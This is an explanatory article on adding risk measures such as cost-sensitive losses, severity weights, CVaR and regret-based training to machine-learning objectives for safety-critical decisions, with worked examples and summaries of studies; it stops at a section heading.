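# Risk measures in the training objectives of machine-learning models for safety-critical decisions

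## What does ordinary training leave out when errors can cause serious harm?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, destroy costly equipment or do lasting damage to the environment. Examples include collision avoidance in aircraft and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant. Engineers now use machine-learning models within such systems or as advisers alongside them. Most of the models' mistakes do little harm and a few can be disastrous, but standard training gives them all the same importance. Researchers in statistics, structural engineering, finance and robotics have developed ways to build the severity of errors into training. In 2018 DNV GL (now DNV), a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and offshore installations and inspects them, recommended that developers of high-risk systems do so.

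### Training by average loss

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable parameters. It takes an input $x$, such as the sensor readings from a pump, and returns a prediction $h(x)$ of a quantity $y$ that is not yet known, such as whether the pump will fail within a week. Training sets the parameters using past cases where both $x$ and $y$ are known. The designer chooses a loss $L(h(x), y)$, which scores each prediction against the truth, with larger numbers being worse. The usual loss for numerical predictions is the squared error, so predicting 7 when the truth is 10 gives a loss of 9. The simplest loss for yes-or-no predictions is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

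Ideally the designer would make the expected loss small over all the cases that the model will ever meet:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(h(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows the probability distribution of future cases. Training therefore works with the $m$ cases on record:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

This average is the objective function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and the procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. It is justified because, if the recorded cases come independently from the same distribution as future ones, the average approaches the expected loss as $m$ grows. With few cases and a very flexible model, the average and the expected loss can differ widely, so designers restrict the model or add a penalty for complexity.

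Statisticians call $R(h)$ the "risk" of the model, but safety engineers use the word for a possible harm, its probability, and how much is known about either. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) compares the two meanings, starting from a definition of safety in the engineering literature. Every outcome of a system has a cost, and an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. If the probabilities are known, risk is the expected cost of harm. If they are unknown or only partly known, there is also epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that could in principle be remedied. Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty for harmful events. On this definition, trivial errors are not a safety problem, however many there are, and a low calculated risk does not make a system safe if the probabilities are guesses.

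To avoid confusion, "risk" on its own here means expected loss and nothing more.

### A more accurate model that does more harm

Suppose that a monitoring system classifies 10,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous. It can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, which is a warning or protective action when there is no danger. Model A misses 30% of the dangerous situations and raises false alarms in 3% of the ordinary ones. Model B misses 5% and raises false alarms in 4%. We count the harm from a false alarm as 1 and the harm from a missed danger as 100.

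| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (9,900 ordinary situations) | 297 | 396 |
| Missed dangers (100 dangerous situations) | 30 | 5 |
| All errors | 327 | 401 |
| Accuracy | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| Total cost | 3,297 | 896 |

A scores better in training that counts errors, although it does nearly four times as much harm. Its error rate is one percentage point lower on the ordinary situations, which means 99 fewer errors, and 25 percentage points higher on the dangerous ones, which means only 25 more.

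The result does not depend on the exact figure of 100, because B does less total harm once a missed danger is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. That threshold rises as danger becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 situations were dangerous, a missed danger would have to be about forty times as harmful for B to be the better choice. To judge whether accuracy is a good enough measure, a designer therefore needs to know how rare the dangerous cases are and how much worse it is to get them wrong, neither of which accuracy includes. Other common scores have the same gap. *LOCUS* (2026), which proposes a score for flagging individual predictions likely to have a large loss, points out that root-mean-square error and the area under the ROC curve (a common score for classifiers) also summarise performance over all cases, while in medicine, credit and autonomous systems rare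 large errors account for most of the real harm.

### Varshney's case against the average

The example assumes that someone has already put a number on the harm from each kind of error. Varshney's first complaint is that ordinary training doesn't require this. The loss is an abstract distance between a prediction and the truth, whereas people care about injury, death or a ruined life. The harm may also depend on the input. An error of five bar in a predicted pressure hardly matters in a vessel running far below its limit, but it may be fatal in one running close to it, yet $L(h(x), y)$ can be the same for both. A loss that reflects harm would therefore need to depend on the input as well, in the form $L(x, h(x), y)$.

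Finding such a loss is hard. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer treatment of the same argument, note that machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars can produce too many different outcomes for anyone to list, let alone quantify the harm of each. People also value outcomes differently. A loan applicant wants approval whatever the forecast, while the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay. The harm an error causes also depends on the equipment and people around the model. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, explain that accidents usually happen when a wrong output leads to a wrong operational decision and independent barriers, such as a human override or an automatic shutdown, then fail to stop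 the consequences. A wrong output that is only a nuisance on a platform with working barriers can therefore be catastrophic on one without them.

A second complaint is that a safety-critical system may handle too few cases for good and bad luck to cancel out, which makes averages less informative. A web portal that chooses news stories can evaluate its model on millions or billions of clicks, while a hospital may use a diagnostic model on a handful of patients. Varshney points out that the average loss over the cases a system actually handles can be far above the expected loss, even for the model that minimizes expected loss.

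If an operator uses model B for just 100 situations from the same mix, the expected cost is about 9, but the operator is unlikely to see a cost near 9. There is about a 95% chance of no missed danger and a cost around 4, and about a 5% chance of at least one missed danger and a cost above 100. (For model A, the chance of at least one missed danger is about 26%.) Judging a model by its average cost also assumes that better results elsewhere can make up for a bad one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) criticizes learning methods that optimistically try uncertain actions for assuming that later gains can offset early mistakes, which is inappropriate when a mistake causes irreparable damage.

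Limiting how often failures occur helps less than it seems to. As *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains, a guarantee that results will fall below some threshold in, for example, at most 1% of cases doesn't limit how far below it they fall. Such a guarantee allows a 1% chance of an explosion as well as a 1% chance of a bruise.

Varshney's remaining objection is that the recorded cases may come from a different distribution than the future ones, perhaps in a way nobody can determine. Even if the distribution is the same, the recorded cases may leave large regions of the input space empty because situations there are improbable. Predictions in those regions depend entirely on the assumptions built into the model, and a low average loss on the recorded cases gives no evidence that those predictions are accurate.

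These arguments rest on definitions rather than experiments. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that empirical risk minimisation has an explicit objective that automatically lowers the probability of harm, which many branches of engineering lack. They conclude only that minimising empirical risk is "not always a sufficient objective".

The complaints seem best treated separately, since they call for different remedies. A designer can answer the first by weighting each error according to the harm it would do. The objective is still an average, but of a better quantity. The second is a reason to replace the average with another risk measure, meaning another rule for turning a whole distribution of losses into one number. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. Neither change addresses the third complaint. In *Credal Machine Learning for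 Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) agree that a model with a low mean error is unsafe if its losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are not rare enough. But they warn that training on CVaR is unreliable when the learner does not know the true distribution of losses, because estimates are prone to error in the tail, which is the part CVaR depends on.

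A more radical objection would apply even to a perfect measure of harm. According to McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, Koopman and Widen hold that safety for autonomous systems means satisfying a set of constraints rather than optimising to reduce risk. Sufficient risk reduction would be one constraint, alongside legal and ethical ones. In the example above, a rule that the system may miss at most 1% of dangers would exclude both A and B, however low B's total cost. The cost can still help a designer choose among the models that pass, but a low value of the objective cannot by itself certify a system as safe.

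### The 2018 recommendation

In *AI + Safety*, a DNV GL position paper on machine learning for events of low probability and high consequence, Agrell, Hafver and colleagues (2018) give five recommendations. In the fourth, they describe it as "essential" that developers of high-risk systems build a risk measure into the objective function that training optimises. The measure should penalise wrong predictions where the consequences are serious, so that the analyst, human or machine, understands that operating in that region is dangerous. They add, less strongly, that the same measure "can also" guide the adaptive exploration of a safety-critical system, in which engineers use the results so far to decide which simulation or physical test to run next.

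The paper gives three reasons for this, taken from a conference paper of the same year by Agrell, Eldevik and colleagues on the pitfalls of machine learning for tail events. First, high stakes reduce the tolerance for wrong predictions. Second, critical consequences are usually associated with tail events, for which data are scarce, so predictions are most uncertain where they matter most. Third, the models that fit complex data well are often opaque, which makes them harder to prove wrong and harder to trust.

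Only the low tolerance for error directly supports changing the objective. Scarcity of data explains why an average over the record neglects the tail, but a penalty on serious errors has little effect if the record contains almost none of the situations in which they occur. Scarcity is a much better argument for the second half of the recommendation, since well-chosen tests can supply the missing cases. Neither half does much about opacity, because a neural network trained on a different objective is just as hard to interpret.

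An example in the position paper shows how badly a model can fail outside the range its data cover. Agrell and colleagues simulated the roughly 8,500 shots of a professional golf tournament. A model fitted to such data could advise a player well on which club to use, but its advice would be worthless on the moon. With almost no atmosphere, backspin no longer affects the flight of the ball, and the pitching wedge, the shortest-hitting club in their simulation on Earth, becomes the longest. Engineers could work this out from the equations of motion, but not by reweighting the 8,500 shots. Agrell and colleagues therefore also recommend that engineers combine data with knowledge of physics and causes, and treat uncertainty rigorously.

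As a position paper, it argues for a direction and does not specify a method. It leaves the choice of risk measure open, and its only worked use of one, a demonstration of risk-based sampling, belongs to the second half of the proposal. Either harm-weighted average loss or the average of the worst cases would fit the wording of the first half. A later passage counts against the plain average. There the paper warns that expected values may hide information about potential catastrophes, and that a model that is acceptable 99% of the time may be useless if errors in the remaining 1% have severe consequences.

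DNV has since widened its focus from the model to the whole AI-enabled system. In a position paper presented in March 2026, DNV calls for continuous assurance of that system, including the people who work with it and the conditions in which it operates (DNV, 2026). A better training objective can provide only some of the evidence needed for this assurance.

### Surrogate models and the two kinds of uncertainty

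Where accidents are too rare or too dangerous to learn from, engineers can often simulate them. But a single run of a detailed physical simulation may take days, which is too long for a system that must decide in seconds. Running every case in advance is also impractical. Ten inputs with only five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations, which would take more than a thousand years at one hour per run.

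The usual solution is a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of simulation runs. For safety work, Agrell and colleagues want a surrogate that also reproduces the simulation exactly at the inputs already run and estimates its own uncertainty everywhere else. They call this an emulator. The standard example is the Gaussian process, which gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every input. Physical knowledge can reduce the uncertainty where there are few runs. *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints* (Agrell, 2019) develops a way to make the whole curve satisfy conditions such as "the output never falls as this input rises".

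The meaning of the standard deviation depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Some of it is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the world. For example, nobody can say today how high next winter's largest wave will be. The rest is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge that a measurement or another run could remove.

Suppose a surrogate for a simulation predicts a stress of 90 in a steel part under a certain load, with a standard deviation of 10, and the part breaks at 100. If the error is normally distributed, the calculated probability of failure is about 16%. Because the simulation is deterministic and returns the same stress every time, this figure reflects the engineers' uncertainty about what it would return. If they run it at that load and it returns 85, the probability drops to zero, as far as the simulation can be trusted. Now suppose the stress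 is known to be 90, but the strength varies between parts, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The probability of failure is again about 16%, but now about one part in six will break, and further simulation can't change that. The engineers would have to make the parts stronger or reduce the load.

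## How can the severity of an error be written into the loss?

Designers can make the loss depend on harm by setting a penalty for each kind of error, weighting each training example separately, or making the loss rise faster for errors in the dangerous direction. Training then works much as before, but designers have to put numbers on the harm. They usually do this by judgement, although they can sometimes get the numbers from a simulation of the consequences.

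### Three ways to change the loss

A cost for each kind of error suits a model that chooses between classes. Let $C(i, j)$ be the cost of predicting class $i$ when the truth is class $j$. If the model gives a probability $h_i(x)$ to each class, training can minimise the cost that those probabilities imply:

$$L(h(x), y) = \sum_i C(i, y)\, h_i(x)$$

Suppose a vehicle's camera faces a pedestrian. Mistaking the pedestrian for a cyclist carries a penalty of 2, and mistaking the pedestrian for a lamp post carries a penalty of 100. A model that assigns 90% to "pedestrian", 8% to "cyclist" and 2% to "lamp post" has a loss of 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.16, nearly all of it from the lamp post.

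A severity weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss of a whole example:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The weight can depend on anything recorded about the case, such as how close a vessel is to its pressure limit. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles the objective without moving its minimum. Very unequal weights also make the average noisier. If 10 examples out of 1,000 have weight 99 and the rest have weight 1, the weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 40 examples.

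An asymmetric loss suits numerical predictions where erring in one direction is worse. Suppose each unit of underestimate costs $a$ and each unit of overestimate costs $b$:

$$L(h(x), y) = \begin{cases} a\,(y - h(x)) & \text{if } y > h(x) \\ b\,(h(x) - y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by $a$ per unit when the truth lies above it and increases the loss by $b$ per unit when the truth lies below it. These effects balance when the truth lies below the prediction with probability $a/(a+b)$. With $a = 99$ and $b = 1$, the ideal prediction is therefore a value that the truth exceeds only 1% of the time. For a normally distributed pressure with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, that value is about 113. The loss adds a safety margin of 23 above the mean, and the margin would be wider if the pressure were harder to predict.

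### From costs to a decision threshold

For a yes-or-no alarm, the costs lead directly to a rule. As Elkan explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable one. Let $p$ be the probability of danger, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed danger, and suppose for now that correct predictions cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good when

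$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If the loss weights misses and false alarms equally, the system should raise the alarm when the probability of a hazard exceeds 0.5, the threshold used by a classifier built for accuracy. Weighting a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm lowers the threshold to 0.01, so the system should raise the alarm even when it is almost 99% likely that nothing is wrong.

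In practice, correct predictions often have a cost too. An emergency shutdown loses the same production whether or not the danger was real. If a shutdown costs 1 and a missed danger costs 100, waiting has an expected cost of $100p$, so the threshold is again 0.01. Elkan warns that designers can easily make the mistake of measuring different costs from different baselines. His example is a well-known set of German credit data, whose published costs are 0 for refusing a loan to a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. The bank's cash position is the same after either refusal, so the two costs should be equal.

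The threshold can also change from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank checks card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because the customer is annoyed, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A monitoring system could lower its alarm threshold in the same way for a vessel near its limit, without changing the model.

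Besides acting or waiting, a system can refer a case to a human reviewer. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the thresholds for this option. If the loss is 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed danger, the system should decide "no danger" when the probability of danger is below 0.05, decide "danger" when it is above 0.8, and refer every case in between. Without a reviewer, there would be a single threshold at 0.2. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never errs and that the model is calibrated, meaning that danger occurs in 5% of the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 5%.

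### Elkan's objection to changing the training

If the predicted probabilities are right, the decision threshold already accounts for the costs of errors. Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as they are and using the costs only when making the decision.

Weighting the dangerous examples would, in the ideal case, produce the same decisions by a longer route. If each dangerous example has a weight of $w$ and each ordinary one a weight of 1, a model that would have predicted $p$ will instead predict

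$$p' = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + (1 - p)}$$

With $w = 99$, a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.99. An alarm set at 0.5 on the weighted model therefore goes off in the same cases as an alarm set at 0.01 on the plain one. Elkan proves a general version of this result for designers who change the proportions of the two classes in the training data. Leaving the severity of errors out of training is also more convenient, because the designer only has to change the threshold if a false alarm turns out to be twice as harmful as expected.

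Elkan expected changing the class proportions in the training data to have little effect because of how the methods of the time worked. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so the change affects only its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree grows in almost the same shape after the change. Pruning, which removes branches to keep a tree simple, does depend on the proportions. When dangerous cases are rare, a standard pruning method often cuts the tree down to a single node that labels everything "safe". Elkan therefore recommends smoothing the probabilities and pruning little or not at all.

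In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the objection with modern neural networks. They trained networks to recognise conditions in chest X-rays and objects in CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. In most of the comparisons, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They either used the weights in training or trained without them and converted the predictions afterwards with the formula above. They then scored both versions on the weighted loss, the quantity that weighted training minimises. Unweighted training followed by conversion gave the lower average loss in every comparison. The loss was 7% lower for pneumonia, 27% lower for images of cats, and 1.4% lower for infiltration, another finding on chest X-rays. The classifications differed less than the probabilities did, and for two of the X-ray conditions the weighted accuracy was the same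 on average.

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that heavy weights reduce what the model gains by learning. Suppose that half of the X-rays in some group show pneumonia, and the model learns to split the group into two halves, one with a 20% probability of pneumonia and the other with 80%. The ordinary log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, falls by 28%. The weighted log loss falls by only 15%, because the weights have already pushed all the predicted probabilities of pneumonia above 96%. Since training follows the slope of the loss, it gets less guidance from a flatter loss.

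This isn't quite conclusive. When the threshold is 0.01, dividing that group changes no decision, since an alarm is raised at both 20% and 80%. Autor and colleagues note that the weighted loss is steeper at extreme probabilities, and they acknowledge that weighted training might do better where the early learning is easy. Their networks presumably needed to learn the coarse distinctions before the fine ones, and a simpler model may not have the capacity to learn both.

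### When a threshold is not enough

*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that applying a threshold to an ordinary fitted model becomes optimal as the data grow, provided the model can represent the true probabilities. Otherwise, the threshold does worse than the best the model could achieve, and the best parameters depend on the ratio of the costs.

For example, suppose a system monitors 1,000 situations in each of three ranges of a sensor reading. One situation is dangerous in the low range, 100 in the middle range and 500 in the high range. A false alarm has a severity of 1 and a missed danger has a severity of 99. The model can divide the readings at only one point, with one probability on each side.

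Training on the ordinary log loss puts the division between the middle and high ranges, where it improves the predictions most. The low and middle ranges then share a probability of about 0.05, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.01, so the system raises an alarm in all 3,000 situations, at a total cost of 2,399. Training with a weight of 99 on the dangerous examples puts the division between the low and middle ranges instead. The system then stays silent in the low range, where it misses one danger, and the total cost falls to 1,499. The weights help here because the model can assign only two probabilities. A model that could assign three would reach the same 1,499 with ordinary training and the 0.01 threshold.

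The 5% in this example is calibrated, since about 5% of the situations in the two ranges together are dangerous, but it is a bad guide to the danger in either range alone. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that calibration controls only the average among cases with the same predicted probability, not the individual cases.

Poor calibration is a more obvious problem. If a model assigns a 0.5% probability of danger to cases where the true probability is 2%, a 1% threshold will miss all of them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. Engineers can correct the probabilities on held-out cases, but very low thresholds require a lot of data. A thousand cases with a true danger rate of 0.5% will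 contain about five dangerous ones, and quite often three or seven, so it is hard to tell whether the true rate is above or below 1%. Weighted training relies on the same few dangerous examples, so it does not avoid this shortage.

A threshold also requires a decision step after the prediction, but some models pass a predicted number straight to a controller. If that number is only the mean pressure of 90, the controller can't determine whether the right margin is 5 or 25, so the loss has to build the margin into the prediction. If the model passes on a whole distribution, Elkan's approach works again, and the controller can use the value that the true pressure exceeds only 1% of the time.

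In other systems, the controller compares the predicted values of several actions and chooses the action with the highest. Suppose an aircraft's collision avoidance system has to choose between climbing, whose true value is 10, and levelling off, whose true value is 9. If a model predicts 12 for climbing, the system still recommends climbing. If it predicts 8, the system recommends levelling off instead. Both predictions are off by 2, so they have the same squared error, but only the underestimate changes the recommendation. For levelling off, only an overestimate would change it.

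ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, bases its advice on very large tables of precomputed values. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate these tables. They used an asymmetric loss to keep the values accurate while preserving the order of preference among the possible advisories, so that compression would not change the advice. The networks needed a thousandth of the storage, which is small enough for existing avionics, and in simulation they improved the system's safety and efficiency.

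### Severity weights in robot navigation

Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, gives a detailed account of what severity weights do to a warning system. In a preprint with no co-authors, Ferzana simulated 2,000 journeys of a wheeled robot across a 20-metre square with eight round obstacles. A classifier looked at one second of motion and sensor data and predicted whether a failure would occur in the next five seconds. Straying more than 3 metres from the direct path had a cost of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 5, and a collision had a cost of 25. The weight of each training example was

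$$w = 1 + \lambda c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the worst failure ahead and $\lambda$ sets how much severity matters. With $\lambda = 2$, an ordinary example has a weight of 1, a path deviation 3, a near miss 11 and a collision 51.

Ferzana also tried adaptive weights, which increase both $c$ and $\lambda$ as conditions get worse. Before rescaling, a near miss counts for 8.5 in the most favourable conditions, but for over 57 when the robot is right beside an obstacle, even if it is stationary and its sensors agree.

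The table gives results for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. High-severity recall is the share of cases with a cost of 5 or more that the model detects, and the last column is the total cost of the failures it misses, averaged over five test sets.

| Method | High-severity recall | False-positive rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for class balance only | 0.851 | 0.143 | 1,940 |
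| Standard training with a different threshold | 0.918 | 0.237 | 1,044 |
| Fixed severity weights | 0.985 | 0.333 | 313 |
| Adaptive severity weights | 0.998 | 0.499 | 82 |

Each method misses less than the one above it but raises more false alarms. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost of a false alarm, which the last column leaves out. For the evaluation, Ferzana kept all the failures but only about a ninth of the ordinary cases. With the original proportion of ordinary cases, going from class balance to fixed severity weights would add roughly 10,000 false alarms per test set and reduce the missed cost by about 1,600 units. The change is worthwhile only if the cost of a false alarm is less than about a sixth of the cost of a path deviation.

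The weights could be teaching the model to recognise danger better, or only making it predict danger more often. Ferzana separated these effects for the adaptive weights by using separate journeys to set thresholds that gave both weighted models a false-positive rate of about 0.333. Recall was then 0.986 with adaptive weights and 0.984 with fixed ones. Nearly all of the adaptive weights' advantage therefore came from a more cautious operating point, which a designer could get by moving the threshold.

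That test compares two kinds of weighting, so it doesn't show how fixed weights would compare with unweighted training at the same false-positive rate. The threshold row in the table doesn't show this either, because its false-positive rate is lower. When Ferzana added the fixed weights, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks failures above ordinary cases across all thresholds, fell from 0.943 to 0.934. The weights therefore did not improve the ranking overall, although they may have improved it at the more cautious thresholds. More flexible classifiers had little room to improve. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, already detected 99.8% of the high-severity cases without severity weights.

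A higher $\lambda$ makes the model more cautious. When Ferzana increased it from 0 to 4, the recall of logistic regression rose from 0.823 to 0.995, while its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.851 to 0.780. The exact costs mattered less, since recall was still 0.960 with lower costs of 1, 2 and 5.

The main simulation contained no collisions, so the weight of 51 was never used and every high-severity case was a near miss. Ferzana therefore ran another 600 journeys with a less careful robot, of which 108 ended in contact. Fixed weights raised the recall of collisions from 0.850 to 0.966, but they also raised the false-positive rate from 0.235 to 0.413. Adaptive weights raised recall to 0.984 and the false-positive rate to 0.799. A warning system that raises the alarm in four out of five ordinary situations is of little use unless stopping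 the robot has almost no downside.

### Weights for harm, danger and the size of an error

The weights in Ferzana's study at least follow a scale of harm. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used such a scale, supplied by air traffic controllers. The task was to turn a controller's instruction to a pilot into a structured record of actions and details. Forty controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each type of information. An aircraft's altitude or call sign received a weight of 1, its heading 0.8, a radio frequency 0.4 and the name of the control unit 0.2. Chang and colleagues then trained the same language model, Qwen3-8B, with the ordinary loss and with a version that put more weight on the critical words.

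On 500 test instructions, the share of records with every action and detail correct rose from 39.6% to 58.4%. A score that penalises critical omissions heavily rose from 0.515 to 0.686, which is expected because it resembles the training objective. The share of fully correct records ignores the severity weights, as does the ordinary F1 score for individual details, which rose from 0.700 to 0.772, so the weighting did not visibly reduce ordinary accuracy in this case. Elkan's alternative would be awkward to apply because the model writes out a record word by word and gives no single probability of danger to compare with a threshold. However, the evidence is one comparison on one model, and the better version still got something wrong in more than 40% of the instructions.

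Expert ratings do not guarantee an improvement. In *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson (2022) rated the likelihood and impact of confusing each pair of classes in CIFAR images, and found nine pairs whose risk was too high. For each pair they trained networks with a weight of 2, 5 or 10 in the loss. The residual risk, which is the total amount by which the risks exceed the tolerated level, averaged 5.45 for the weighted networks and 5.17 for the unweighted ones, so it was slightly higher with the weights alone. One likely reason is that each weighted network targeted a single pair, while the residual risk covers all pairs. Another is that the weight applies to a whole class, so it penalises every mistake about a truck, for example, when only one of those mistakes may be dangerous. A combination of ten networks reduced the residual risk to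 0.23, but the algorithm that chose the combination minimised residual risk directly, so this reduction cannot be attributed to the weights in the loss.

Other weights follow the danger of the situation. Ning, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *STRAP*, predicted the paths of vehicles on motorways over the next five seconds. They multiplied the loss by a factor that grows as other vehicles come closer and as a collision becomes more imminent:

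$$\gamma = \max\left[\exp(R^s + R^o) - \beta,\ 1\right]$$

Here $R^s$ measures how close the surrounding vehicles are, $R^o$ measures how near the predicted paths come to a collision and how soon, and $\beta$ is a constant. The factor is at least 1 for every example. In the most dangerous cases, with a collision less than a second away, it reduced the typical error from 3.61 to 3.53 metres. The error stayed at 1.87 metres where no collision threatened. The factor helped in the cases it was meant to, but only by about 2%. Ning and colleagues report much larger improvements over earlier models, but their network achieved nearly all of these with the ordinary loss too.

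This factor still does not measure the harm a particular error does. If a car is about to cut in, for example, the factor is the same whether the model predicts that the car will come a metre closer than it does, which may cause needless braking, or that it will stay a metre further away, which may cause a crash.

Weights that depend only on the size of the error are the least closely tied to harm. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) predicted where pedestrians at a German junction would be over the next 2.4 seconds. They multiplied the squared error by 1.2 whenever the prediction was off by more than a metre along either coordinate. Among 59,095 test cases, the number with an average error above one metre fell from 247 to 161, and the mean error fell from 0.210 to 0.190 metres. These figures come from one junction,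 with no indication of how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

Fewer large errors may well make a braking system safer, but Avineri and colleagues say their results are not evidence of a lower crash risk and that the one-metre limit is their own practical choice. Their loss gives extra weight to a 1.1-metre error about someone walking along the far pavement, but not to a 0.9-metre error that places a pedestrian on the kerb when they are stepping in front of a car.

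## How can the harm done by a prediction error be computed?

Designers who know how the rest of the system uses a prediction can compute the harm done by an error. They can give the decision step a wrong prediction, work out what the system would do, and compare the outcome with what a correct prediction would have led to.

Similar errors can have very different outcomes. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran object detectors on driving images at low and high resolution, passed the results to controllers, and scored the controllers' decisions against the true scene. In one image, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the detector had missed at low resolution, and the car rightly slowed down. In another, it also revealed a missed bus, but the bus's estimated position was wrong, so the car braked hard for something that was not in its way. With one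 braking controller, the higher resolution changed the score in only 273 of 3,376 images. Across the study's datasets and controllers, between 34% and 62% of such changes were for the worse.

### Regret and decision-focused learning

Regret is the difference between the result of the decision a prediction leads to and the result of the best decision available. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. The driver doesn't need a precise prediction for the third route, as long as it is clearly the slowest, but a small error in the prediction for either of the other two can change the driver's choice.

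Let $c$ be the list of true travel times and $\hat{c}$ the predicted ones. A decision $w$ has a 1 for the chosen route and a 0 for the others, so $c^\top w$ is the time that the chosen route really takes. If $w^*(c)$ is the best decision for the times $c$, then

$$\text{Regret}(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Decision-focused learning trains a model to reduce regret instead of prediction error. Training follows the slope of the objective, but regret is flat almost everywhere. If the model predicts 13 minutes for the first route and 12 for the second, the driver takes the second and loses 2 minutes. Improving the first prediction to 12.5 leaves the regret at 2. The regret drops to zero only when that prediction falls below 12, and it does so all at once.

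Training therefore uses a substitute loss. A common one is SPO+ (from "smart predict, then optimise"), which Elmachtoub and Grigas developed. It starts from the travel times that would result if every prediction error were twice as large, $\tilde{c} = 2\hat{c} - c$. The loss is the amount by which the truly best route is slower than the fastest one on those exaggerated times:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \tilde{c}^\top w^*(c) - \tilde{c}^\top w^*(\tilde{c})$$

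For the predicted times of 13, 12 and 30 minutes, the exaggerated times are 16, 12 and 30. The route that is truly best has an exaggerated time of 16 minutes and the fastest has one of 12, so the loss is 4. The table compares this prediction with two others.

| Predicted times | Total squared error | Route chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 20 | 100 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 11.5, 12, 30 | 2.25 | First | 0 | 1 |
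| 13, 12, 30 | 9 | Second | 2 | 4 |

An error of 10 minutes on the third route does no harm, although its squared error is by far the largest. The second row has a small loss even though the driver makes the right choice, because doubling the error would reverse that choice. Whenever the loss is positive, training lowers the predicted time of the truly best route and raises that of its rival. The SPO+ loss is never smaller than the regret, so a low SPO+ loss guarantees a low regret.

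That guarantee applies to the average as well, but the average can be low even when some cases are bad. Mandi and colleagues tested SPO+ on a simulated road network and measured the average regret of the 10% of trips with the highest regret. On standard data, this average was 0.53 after training on squared error and 0.38 after training with SPO+. They then made some roads very fast 80% of the time and very slow otherwise, and SPO+ raised the average from 5.36 to 11.04. A version that gives more weight to high-regret trips, in effect a form of CVaR training, lowered it to 4.99.

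Regret can also differ from harm. In another example from Mandi and colleagues, one route always takes 30 minutes. An alternative usually takes 40, but one time in ten a tunnel is open and it takes 5. The first route has a regret of 25 minutes when the tunnel is open, while the alternative has a regret of 10 when it is closed. The alternative is therefore better when judged by the worst 10% of regrets, yet an ambulance service would surely prefer the route that never takes more than 30 minutes. Average regret and average travel time rank the routes the same way, because calculating regret subtracts the same best available time from both.

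### From one decision to a sequence

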